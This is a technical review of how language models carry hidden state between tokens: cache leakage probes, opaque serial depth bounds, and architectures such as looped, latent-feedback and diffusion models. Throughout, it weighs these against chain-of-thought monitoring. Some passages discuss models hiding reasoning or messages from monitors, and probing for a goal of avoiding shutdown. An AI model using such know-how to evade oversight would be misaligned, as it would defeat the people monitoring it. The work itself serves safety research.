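There were only 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each in the normal condition and 8 in the other. Random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain a drop of 15 points, since it would give the difference a standard error of about 3.4. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from lost information, because the recomputed entries were also unfamiliar to the model, which had trained only with summaries whose entries were computed alongside their blocks. Other methods, such as InftyThink, train models to continue from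 the summary's text alone, and a model trained that way might lose less.

### Recovering a deleted passcode

Kontonis and colleagues also tested what the summaries' cache entries contain. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a piece of reasoning and ran the model with its usual masking. The text of the summaries was unrelated to the passcode. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict each digit from a summary's keys and values. None of the test passcodes had appeared in training, and random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

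| Summary | Could it attend to the passcode? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, written before the passcode | No | Chance | Chance |
| Second, written with its block in view | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, written after the block's deletion | No | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The passcode's own entries were no longer available, so the information in the third summary must have come through the second summary's entries. The first summary is the control, because finding the digits there too would have suggested a flaw in the test.

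The figures are averages per digit. At 26.7% per digit, the probe would get all five digits right in about 0.1% of cases if its errors were independent, so the probe cannot recover most of the passcode. The signal was much stronger in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the third summary was 10.8% from the fourth layer and 26.5% from the last.

In a small four-layer model trained on artificial data, some of the signal remained up to seven steps away from the deleted block. The signal's strength stayed the same during training while the model got better at its task. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the architecture rather than from training. The passcode was useless for the reasoning, so the probe shows what gets through but not whether the model uses it. The recomputation experiment is better evidence of use, but it can't show which information mattered.

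### What an exact rebuild restores

A program can rebuild the original cache from the same tokens if each token has the same position and attends to the same earlier tokens as before. Programs that serve many users rely on this when they delete, or "evict", part of an idle conversation's cache and recompute it later. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes a method that deletes the cache entries for the early part of a conversation and keeps those for the later part. When the user returns, the program recomputes the missing entries from the stored text. The later entries are still valid because the text before them hasn't changed.

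The rebuilt numbers may still differ slightly from the originals because of rounding. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, while adding 2 at once gives 258. Chips usually keep more digits within a single sum and round when they store the result, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

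The order of additions depends on how the program splits a calculation across the chip. The program may split the work differently for a long prompt than for a single new token, or for a batch of 50 conversations than for a batch of two. The same conversation can therefore produce slightly different keys and values depending on how many other requests the chip is processing.

If rounding changes a token, the two runs process different texts from then on. A researcher can prevent this by feeding in the recorded tokens instead of sampling new ones. Running the same text with several batch sizes then shows how large the rounding differences are, so the researcher can tell them apart from the effects of missing context.

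Higher numerical precision can't make up for missing text. If an auditor has only the prompt and the summaries from a MEMENTO run, replaying them produces the recomputed cache from the experiment, which the original model never had and in which a probe couldn't find the passcode. Replaying the full reasoning without the deletions also produces the wrong cache, because later tokens can then attend to blocks that the original run had already deleted.

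To reproduce the state, the auditor needs all the text, including the deleted parts, and a record of what the program deleted and when. For a copied passage, the auditor also needs the context in which the model first processed it. The record of deletions matters even if the auditor knows the eviction method, because a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the program deletes. The alternative is to save the cache itself during the run.

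## How much can happen inside a single forward pass?

The KV cache can carry information across a long text, but every move from one position to another uses up a layer. In Gemma 3 4B, a chain of computation can therefore pass through at most 34 layers before the model must put a result into a sampled token.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, bases a safety argument on this limit. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down some intermediate results, where a person or another program can read them. The argument is less reassuring if a model can do a lot before it has to write anything, so we need to know how much it can do in a single forward pass.

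### Two steps in one pass

When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model can first find "spider" and then look up the number. The lens readings from Gemma 3 4B fit this, since "spider" appears in earlier layers than "eight" and the model writes no tokens in between.

These readings would also fit a model that had memorised the answer to the whole question and represented spiders only incidentally. That is unlikely, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer and worked in earlier layers than replacing the number itself.

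We can make the question longer by using that number of legs to pick a planet, counting outward from the Sun, and asking for the Greek name of the god it is named after. The chain is now spider, eight, Neptune, Poseidon. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so they have to happen in successive layers. If each took six layers, 34 layers would be enough for five lookups, and a sixth could happen only after the model had written a token.

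The order of the layers also matters. If only the MLP in layer 15 can turn "eight" into "Neptune", but "eight" first appears around layer 29, that MLP has already run, and the model would need another copy of the fact in a later layer. If the model writes "eight" as a token, the token enters the next column at row 0 and can use every layer, including layer 15.

Some chains can be shortened, though. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in sequence, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds, with four sums in the first, two in the second and one in the third. What fits in one pass therefore depends on the length of the shortest chain that any method could use, rather than the number of steps a person would write down.

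### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this idea into a measure. It treats a neural network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

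Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest one. For a network that computes $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$,

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f_\theta$ and $P$ is a path through it. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this condition, a huge table listing the output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and for some very deep designs it would be shallower than the network.

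To get from depth to *opaque* depth, someone has to specify which points in the computation people can read. For an ordinary language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the input and output tokens. Each readable point $u$ is then a function $f^u$ of the readable points that feed into it, and

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\; \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

A standard transformer does the most computation in a single forward pass when it produces the last token of the longest text it accepts. Writing a thousand tokens of reasoning doesn't raise this maximum, because each new token begins a new forward pass.

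Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. The algorithm starts at each readable point and works backwards through the network as built:

$$\text{depth}(v) = \text{cost}(v) + \max_{w \to v}\, \text{depth}(w)$$

The depth at an operation $v$ is the number of sequential steps $v$ takes plus the largest depth among the operations $w$ that feed it. The recursion stops when it reaches another readable point, where the depth is 0. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

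Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output.

| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The four neurons in a layer work in parallel, so four multiplications add no more depth than one. The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to sum. The whole network's depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

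### The bounds for Gemma 3

The same method, worked out by hand, gives these bounds for the Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Formula | Bound at the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly affects the depth. For the 4B model, doubling the length adds 10, two for each of the five global layers. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

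Gemma 3 4B can take fewer steps of reasoning than its bound of 6,206 gates, because most of those gates do arithmetic too basic to count as a step. Multiplying a residual vector by one column of a matrix, for example, requires adding 2,560 products, which takes 12 rounds of pairwise addition. A single step of reasoning, such as the lookup from "spider" to "eight", may take several layers, or several hundred gates at about 183 per layer.

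The real depth may also be lower than the bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that applies the algorithm to a model's code. It gave 5,728 for the 1B model and 14,856 for the 27B model, almost 30% more than their hand calculations for the same networks, because it missed simplifications such as including a bias in a sum that the circuit has to compute anyway. Someone might still find a shallower circuit.

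Even the exact depth would describe only what the architecture allows. The program uses only a model's design, so a copy of Gemma with random weights gets the same bound as the trained model. A trained model might use its layers mostly for work that could happen in parallel, or refine one guess through many layers without building a long chain.

The bounds are most useful for comparing designs, but only if the comparison is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues computed a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its MLPs for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B with the same program. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower. But much of the difference comes from other factors, since their example had only 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and they ran the calculation for a text of 512 tokens.

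The limits set by depth are also partly conjecture. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time have no low-depth circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in Markov decision processes, where each action changes the situation in which the next is chosen. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. However, the theory concerns problems of growing size, so we can't use it to determine which particular plan is too long for a 34-layer model.

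### Which outputs count as readable?

The bound depends heavily on which points we count as readable. If we counted a model's chain of thought as unreadable, 1,000 tokens of it would raise Gemma 3 4B's bound from about 6,000 to about 6 million, because every forward pass would extend the same opaque chain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide: testing whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and looking at how the developer trained the model. A model that learned to write by imitating people should use words roughly as people do, unless later training strongly favoured using them differently. Both methods leave room for judgement, and the first requires a finished model.

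Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a more specific rule based on the second approach. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code, images and audio as well as prose.
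- The developer hasn't added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw vectors.
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

The third condition excludes text that looks like reasoning but works as a private channel. A developer could produce such text by training a model to encode its activations as English words and decode them at the next step. For the same reason, the output of a natural language autoencoder doesn't count as readable if training has strongly optimised it to encode activations. The sum of several tokens' embeddings doesn't count either, because the model never received such an input while learning to predict text.

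Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send gradients back through the token. In ordinary training the gradient can't pass through sampling, so training doesn't adjust a word by tiny amounts to make it more useful to the next forward pass. They think the three conditions already imply this requirement, but they state it separately because breaking it would be especially likely to make the text hard to read.

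A developer can determine all of this before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and the plan for running the model. The measure is attractive mainly because a developer could then use it to decide whether to train a model at all.

However, the measure doesn't account for how readable the text is. A model's depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns its reasoning into gibberish. It also stays the same if a developer trains the model to do several steps in one forward pass instead of writing them out, as Deng and colleagues did in 2024, although less of the reasoning is then visible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend the measure as a complement to direct tests of the finished model.

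For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, their measure is roughly

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

For Gemma 3 4B with the longest text it accepts, this gives 34 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,788, less than half of the earlier bound. The formula leaves out details such as Gemma's extra normalisation, and Redwood's gates are more powerful, since one gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A depth figure therefore means little unless the method used to calculate it is also given. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their architectures secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated in the same way.

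They found no open-weight model with a chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000, and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. Depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly for years. There are exceptions. They attribute one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in their definition, because its high figure comes from operations that take many sequential steps but do very little computing.

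### What models solve without written reasoning

Direct tests require a model to answer immediately. In the filler experiments, DeepSeek V3 usually failed to add two recalled facts without filler, and Gemini 3 Pro failed most of the three-step questions. Both models have far more layers than two or three lookups should need, so a shortage of layers can't explain the failures. The models may not have learned the facts in layers where they could combine them.

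If training is what holds models back, better training should let them do more in one pass without added depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports this. It examined two proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its chain of thought: what the model can do without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its written reasoning looks like.

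Performance without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning it predicted text better before any further training. Some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

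In December the pseudonymous draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning, and called on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) reports the post's estimate that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. Barlark is a website written by an AI, so the figure needs checking against the post before anyone relies on it.

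Such tests are hard to run from outside a company because users can't always switch off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark, the post excluded Claude models that reasoned anyway on more than 10% of the samples. For the remaining models, it marked any answer with reasoning as wrong, which would make them look somewhat weaker than they are.

Minutes of human work are also an awkward unit for measuring what a model can do in one forward pass. A person may need 25 minutes to look up ten facts that a model can retrieve in parallel, but only two minutes to do a sum with many dependent steps. An answer without reasoning may also take several forward passes. If the answer is a line of code with 20 tokens, the model runs through its layers again for each token, and the early tokens can record results that the later ones need. Only a one-token answer limits the model to a single pass after the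 question.

So depth has barely changed in open models, but better models do more with the layers they have. The path rule still holds for tasks that are too long for one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025) on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to perform well while hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning.

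This was true of those models but isn't guaranteed to be true of others. The rule requires a long computation to pass through tokens, but the tokens don't have to mean what they appear to mean. In principle, a transformer can hide a message in ordinary-looking text so well that no practical test would detect it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who trained a model to do this would eventually succeed.

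### What a reading from one pass can support

A lens or probe applied to one residual vector can support a claim about what that vector represents at that position and layer. Similarly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe each of their readable points as a snapshot of part of the computation's state, which is far from an explanation of the algorithm. Finding "spider" at layer 22, for example, doesn't show how the model computed it or what the model does next.

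Stronger claims need more evidence, and much of it has to come from other positions or other passes.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This vector represents "rabbit" | A reliable reading at one position and layer |
| The model used "rabbit" to choose this token | A change to that representation that alters the choice |
| The model planned to end the line with "rabbit" | A change made before the line starts that alters words written several passes later |
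| The model believes that the text is in Spanish | The same representation under different wordings, with effects on several tasks |
| The model has the goal of avoiding shutdown | Choices that serve this end in many situations, and that shift when researchers alter the representation |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet meets the standard for a plan because suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the line break changed the last word of the next line. Without that result, "rabbit" might only have been an association with "grab it".

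The criterion in the belief row is harder to meet. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5, the model named an author who writes in French but continued the passage in Spanish. A single reading of "Spanish" would have suggested that both tasks relied on one belief. Sonnet apparently had more than one representation of the language and used different ones for different tasks.

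Even if a probe for "wants to avoid shutdown" is active at every token of a long conversation, the model may not be carrying a goal forward through the cache. It could be working out the same thing again at each token because the same emails are still in the context. To distinguish these, a researcher can change the representation only at early positions, leave the text alone, and see whether later choices change. Lindsey's test with the forced word "bread" worked this way.

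Some of this work technically needs only one forward pass, because a researcher can run a finished conversation through the model as a prompt and follow a representation through the whole text. But the text is then fixed, so the model can't act differently after an intervention. To see whether its behaviour changes, the researcher has to let it generate new text, which takes one pass per token.

If a probe finds no plan at layer 20 of one position, the model may still form one in a later layer or at the next line break, or it may represent the plan in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect.

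A model with low serial depth may still have complicated goals. The measure counts computation done while the model runs, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude training from it. A strategy that took many steps to discover during training may take only a few layers to recall, just as a chess player can play a memorised opening without working it out at the board. The depth limit applies to plans the model has to work out from scratch.

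## Which model designs carry more hidden state between tokens?

An ordinary transformer passes only the sampled token and the cached keys and values from one token to the next. Some newer designs change only what happens inside a forward pass. Others let the first layers at a new token use the last layers' results from the previous token.

The table starts with the designs closest to the standard one. Its last column gives the longest chain of computation that can run without going through a token.

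| Design | What carries over besides the sampled token | Longest chain without a token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Keys and values | All the layers, once |
| Widened or rerouted residual stream | Keys and values | All the layers, once |
| Linear attention | One matrix of fixed size per head | All the layers, once, plus a little for long texts |
| Looped, one cache per loop | Keys and values from every loop | Layers × loops |
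| Looped, one cache for all loops | Keys and values, some from later loops | Can grow with every token |
| Latent feedback | Keys and values, plus late-layer vectors | Grows with every token |
| Continuous chain of thought | A vector in place of the token | Grows with every hidden step |
| Text diffusion | Draft tokens and one vector per position | Layers × revisions, if nobody can read the drafts |

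### Changing the residual stream within a pass

In a standard model, each layer receives the plain sum of everything below it. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) list several designs that change this sum. DenseFormer learns a weight for each earlier output, and MUDDFormer computes the weights afresh for each token. Attention Residuals choose them with a softmax over depth:

$$x_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

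Here $v_i$ is the output of sub-layer $i$, $v_0$ is the token's embedding, and the weights $\alpha$ sum to 1. Hyper-Connections keep several parallel streams, as in DeepSeek-V4. The gains are modest but consistent. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, Attention Residuals lowered the loss from 2.058 to 2.042.

None of these designs keeps anything extra after the pass, and the number of layers still limits the length of a chain, but they do make the model's state harder to read. In Gemma 3 4B, row 20 is one vector per position, and every later layer builds on it. With Attention Residuals, neighbouring layers receive different mixtures of the same outputs. A lens applied to one layer's input describes what that layer receives, but a later layer may weight the same outputs quite differently. A researcher can decode each output separately, but can't tell how much it matters to the prediction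 until the later layers have computed their weights.

With four parallel streams, the state at one depth is four vectors. Patching one of them may leave the same information in the other three. Probes are the easiest method to adapt because they can take all four vectors as one long input. These points follow from the formulas, and experiments might show that the difficulties are smaller in practice.

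### A state of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix that stays the same size. It drops the softmax, so a head's result becomes a plain sum and we can move the query outside it:

$$\text{head}_p = \sum_{j \le p} (q_p \cdot k_j)\, v_j = q_p S_p \qquad S_p = \sum_{j \le p} k_j^\top v_j$$

The head now needs only the matrix $S_p$. The program can add each token's contribution to it and delete the key and value. For a head of dimension 256, the matrix has 65,536 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 128 tokens, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Many versions also fade old information by multiplying the matrix by a number $g_p$ between 0 and 1 before each addition:

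$$S_p = g_p\, S_{p-1} + k_p^\top v_p$$

Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are well-known relatives of this design. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers combine such layers with standard attention layers, which can make up for what the linear update can't represent.

Reading a matrix like this is harder than reading a cache. A researcher can look up the key for "dogs" in a cache, but in the matrix that key is already blended with every other token's contribution. If all the keys were perpendicular, a query that matched "dogs" would recover its value exactly. But 256 dimensions have room for only 256 perpendicular keys, so the tokens in a longer text interfere with each other. Each update also overwrites the previous state, so a researcher can study the matrix as it was at token 500 only by saving it at that point or running the text again.

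Some methods carry over well from transformers to other designs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites work by Liang and Pan, who used activation patching on Mamba to find a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Researchers already knew this circuit from transformers.

Each update only multiplies and adds, so a program can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This handles a thousand updates in ten rounds instead of a thousand sequential steps. The state also stays within its layer, as in ordinary attention, so layer 20 at "because" feeds layer 20 at "they". Classic recurrent neural networks, by contrast, apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token. In general, a program can't regroup those steps, so each token adds another sequential step.

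### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. Its residual vectors go through 22 layers, then through the same 22 again. The model runs 44 layers of computation but stores the weights of only 22. Its developers found that a third loop brought small gains and made training slower and less stable.

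Looping may help when a model needs a fact from a layer that has already run, such as the layer that turns "eight" into "Neptune". A looped model runs that layer again in the second loop, without writing a token first. This fits the results of *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study that Raschka describes, in which repeating layers improved multi-step maths but barely changed how many facts a model could store.

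The two applications of a layer use the same weights on different inputs, so they produce different keys and values. Nanbeige keeps a separate cache for each loop. The second loop at "they" attends to keys and values from the second loop at "because", so the model behaves like an ordinary 44-layer transformer whose two halves have the same weights. Apart from the larger cache, nothing new passes between tokens. Serial depth roughly doubles but stays bounded.

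Other models loop more. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers in all. According to Xiong and colleagues, Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times and also uses a form of Attention Residuals. The 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has two initial layers, four shared layers that loop, and two final layers. Running the shared layers 32 times brings the total to 132 layers.

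Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs Huginn can choose 8, 32 or 64. On a test of everyday common sense, performance mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while maths and coding benefited from more. The depth of such a model therefore depends on a setting the operator can change, as well as on the weights.

Lenses and probes still work on individual loops, but a researcher has to record which loop an activation came from as well as which layer. The Jacobian lens also needs a nearer target than the final state.

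### When loops share a cache

Keeping a separate cache for each loop takes a lot of memory. Huginn with 32 loops needs as many cache entries per token for its shared layers as an ordinary model with 128 layers. A model can save memory by giving the loops a limited number of cache slots and letting later loops overwrite earlier loops' entries.

Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loop 6 overwrites the entries from loop 1, loop 7 overwrites those from loop 2, and so on. The first loop of the next token then attends to slot 1, which holds the keys and values that loop 6 computed for the previous token. Results from a late loop therefore reach an early loop of the next token without passing through a sampled token.

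Each new token can then add five loops to the same chain. With four layers per loop, 100 tokens allow a chain of about 2,000 layers, compared with 40 if every loop had its own cache. The model still needs the tokens because each one provides another column, but they could all be dots. Geiping and colleagues describe this scheme for Huginn and note that it makes the computation deeper than the loops at any one token would allow.

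Sharing carries no information down if every loop reads only the first loop's entries. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between both passes. This halved the cache's size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

In an ordinary parallel prefill, the model finishes loop 1 at every position before it starts loop 2, so loop 1 at "dogs" can't receive anything from loop 6 at "like". It can when the model processes tokens one after another, as in decode, because loop 6 at "like" has already run by the time the model reaches "dogs". So a researcher who runs a finished reply through such a model as a prompt may get different residual vectors from the ones the model had while writing it.

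### Latent feedback

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, sends late results back to the first layer deliberately. At each decode step it merges the previous token's final vector $h_{t-1}$ with the embedding $e_t$ of the token just sampled:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The result $u_t$ replaces the plain embedding at row 0 of the new column. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are trained matrices, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1. The old vector supplies the content, and the token's embedding controls how much of each component of that content gets through.

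The new column can use the probabilities of tokens that the program didn't sample, because they can be computed from the vector it receives. A token from this model's vocabulary of 100,352 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector has 1,536 numbers. Merging adds less than 1% to the computation per generated token.

Training is the difficult part because each position needs the final vector of the one before, so the model can't process all positions at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with several parallel passes. After an ordinary first pass, the program shifts the final vectors one position to the right, merges them with the embeddings and runs the whole text again. Each additional pass carries feedback one token further. In one schedule, 75% of the training batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. Including the three-pass batches kept the model stable for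 a thousand passes, but without them it became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than in training.

The models have one billion parameters. The table shows results after instruction tuning for a feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens, with its feedback switched off and on, and for ordinary models trained on 400 billion and one trillion tokens. Training the feedback model took about 1.5 times the usual computation per token.

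| Test | Ordinary, 400B | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary, 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (code, three attempts) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (code, three attempts) | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

Feedback improved all four scores with the same weights. On maths, the model beat an ordinary one trained on 2.5 times as much text, but it didn't on code.

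Before instruction tuning, feedback also often made the written reasoning shorter. We would expect this if the model carries some intermediate results in the vector instead of writing them down. The effect was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the example answers came from ordinary token-by-token reasoning.

### How much does the feedback hide?

Latent feedback sends a vector from the top layer back to the bottom alongside each sampled token, so the chain of computation no longer passes through the sampled tokens alone. In a 24-layer model, a thousand generated tokens allow an unbroken chain of 24,000 layers. The total sequential work is the same as without feedback, since each token starts a new pass in either design. Sheffield and colleagues single out scaled-up versions of latent feedback as especially concerning, because such models could keep reworking the same unreadable state through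 a whole context window.

The text still determines the state, however, so a full-bandwidth transformer, like an ordinary one, can't hold a random choice that is unrecoverable from the text. But recovering the state takes longer. One parallel pass over the text doesn't reproduce the cache, because the model produced each token using a vector that isn't in the text. Rebuilding the cache exactly requires processing the reply token by token.

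Wang and colleagues closely approximated the cache using parallel feedback passes. They tested this on four answers to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens. After three passes, the keys were off by 1.17% and the values by 1.22%, and the most probable next token matched at 99.88% of positions. Rounding caused errors of about 1% even when they supplied the true vectors from the original run.

This result also suggests that this small model used only short hidden chains, although the architecture allows very long ones. Three passes can carry information around the feedback loop only twice, so they couldn't have reproduced the model's state so closely if it had been using the loop to work through a calculation over dozens of tokens. No training batch had more than three passes, so the model may never have had a chance to learn longer chains. A larger model trained over longer stretches could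 behave differently.

Wang and colleagues accept that latent feedback makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and suggest using probes to read the hidden vectors directly. These vectors are at least easy to find, because the program has to save exactly one per token.

### Feedback from more layers

Two later papers change the form of the feedback. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, published in November, add the old vector to the embedding:

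$$u_t = e_t + W\,\text{norm}(h_{t-1})$$

The experiments compared feedback models of 60 to 778 million parameters with ordinary transformers that used the same computation to repeat their training text. With 400 unique training tokens per parameter and a compute budget of two ordinary passes through the data, the feedback models reached the same loss with 44 to 48% less computation. With only 12.5 tokens per parameter, they needed 8% more computation.

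These savings apply only if the developer can't change the model's size. A larger ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation did slightly better in every fitted case, but it would cost more to run and need a larger cache. A company that spends mostly on serving users therefore has more reason to adopt feedback than one that spends mostly on training.

In December, Xiong and colleagues asked whether the final vector is the best one to send back. In a model with eight layers, feeding back the output of the seventh gave a lower loss, and in one with ten layers the eighth was best. The final layer specialises in predicting the next token, which the new column already receives. Their design, Attention Latent Feedback, lets every sub-layer choose among the previous token's outputs at its own depth or deeper. Apart from a factor that matches the sizes of the two terms, sub-layer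 $l$ receives

$$h_{t,l} = (1-\rho_l)\, x_{t,l} + \rho_l \sum_{i \ge l} \beta_{i \to l}\, M_i\, v_{t-1,i}$$

where $x_{t,l}$ is its usual input, $\rho_l$ is the learned share that comes from the previous token, and $M_i$ is a trained matrix that adapts each old output. The weights $\beta$ come from a softmax. The top-layer vector also goes into the next embedding, as in the November design.

In a model with four billion parameters, the design raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 45.1% to 47.0%, while the full-bandwidth version reached 46.3%. Most of the benefit came from nearby layers. The design kept 89 to 94% of its improvement in loss when each sub-layer could use only its own depth and the next three.

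The weights $\beta$ show which depths a sub-layer drew on but, like attention weights, they don't show what information moved. The program keeps these outputs for one token only, so an observer has to copy them before the next token replaces them. In the four-billion-parameter model, they are 25 vectors of 1,024 numbers, about 50 KB at two bytes per number.

### Hidden steps with no token

Latent feedback still produces a word at every step, whereas continuous chain of thought lets the model take some steps without choosing one. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the final vector directly back as the next input and repeats this several times before returning to text. Ten such steps in a 34-layer model involve 340 layers of computation without producing any text.

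Huang, He and colleagues (2026) combine hidden steps with latent feedback in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*. After every ordinary token, they insert a "thought token", a position whose input is the previous vector. The thought token has no vocabulary entry, but it writes keys and values that later positions can use. Its vector then feeds into the next ordinary token.

At the largest training budget, this model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary one with twice the layers (0.718 bits per byte against 0.717), and it had about 46% fewer parameters. Cutting the link from each thought token to the next ordinary token lowered performance towards that of PonderLM-2, an earlier method without the link. So the model benefits from carrying its hidden state between those tokens.

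Huang, He and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of depth: the number of layers a model runs per token and the length of its longest chain of computation. A 16-layer model with one thought token runs 32 layers for each ordinary token, as many as a 32-layer transformer. But its longest chain can continue from token to token, so after 100 tokens it may be 3,200 layers long. Counting layers per token can therefore badly understate the depth of the whole computation.

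Existing tools can read some of these hidden steps. Engels and colleagues review studies of CODI, a method that trains a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors. Researchers found intermediate results in those vectors using the logit lens, and patching the vectors changed the answers as expected. A model trained with CODI learns its hidden steps from written ones, which may keep them close to words. Hidden reasoning learned only from rewards for right answers would be less likely to stay readable.

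### Text diffusion

Diffusion models work on many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind built from a Gemma 4 model, fills a block of 256 positions, called a canvas, with random tokens and then revises them all together. It makes up to 48 revisions, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. Attention runs in both directions within the canvas, so a later word can influence an earlier one. When the canvas is finished, the model adds the text to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

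Two things pass from one revision to the next: the draft tokens and a vector for each position. The vectors come from the predicted scores $\ell^t$, divided by a temperature $\tau_t$ that controls how sharp the probabilities are:

$$S^t = \text{softmax}(\ell^t / \tau_t)\, W_E$$

If the model assigns a probability of 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" at some position, the vector there is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dog", both taken from the embedding matrix $W_E$.

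The upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016 operations if people can't read these drafts, because the 48 revisions then form one chain. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read the drafts, only a single revision counts, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's.

Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma needs anything in the vectors beyond a few likely words. At every position and revision, they kept the tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the rest. Performance on maths, science and coding tests didn't fall. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of the retained tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position, so most of them were early guesses at the text.

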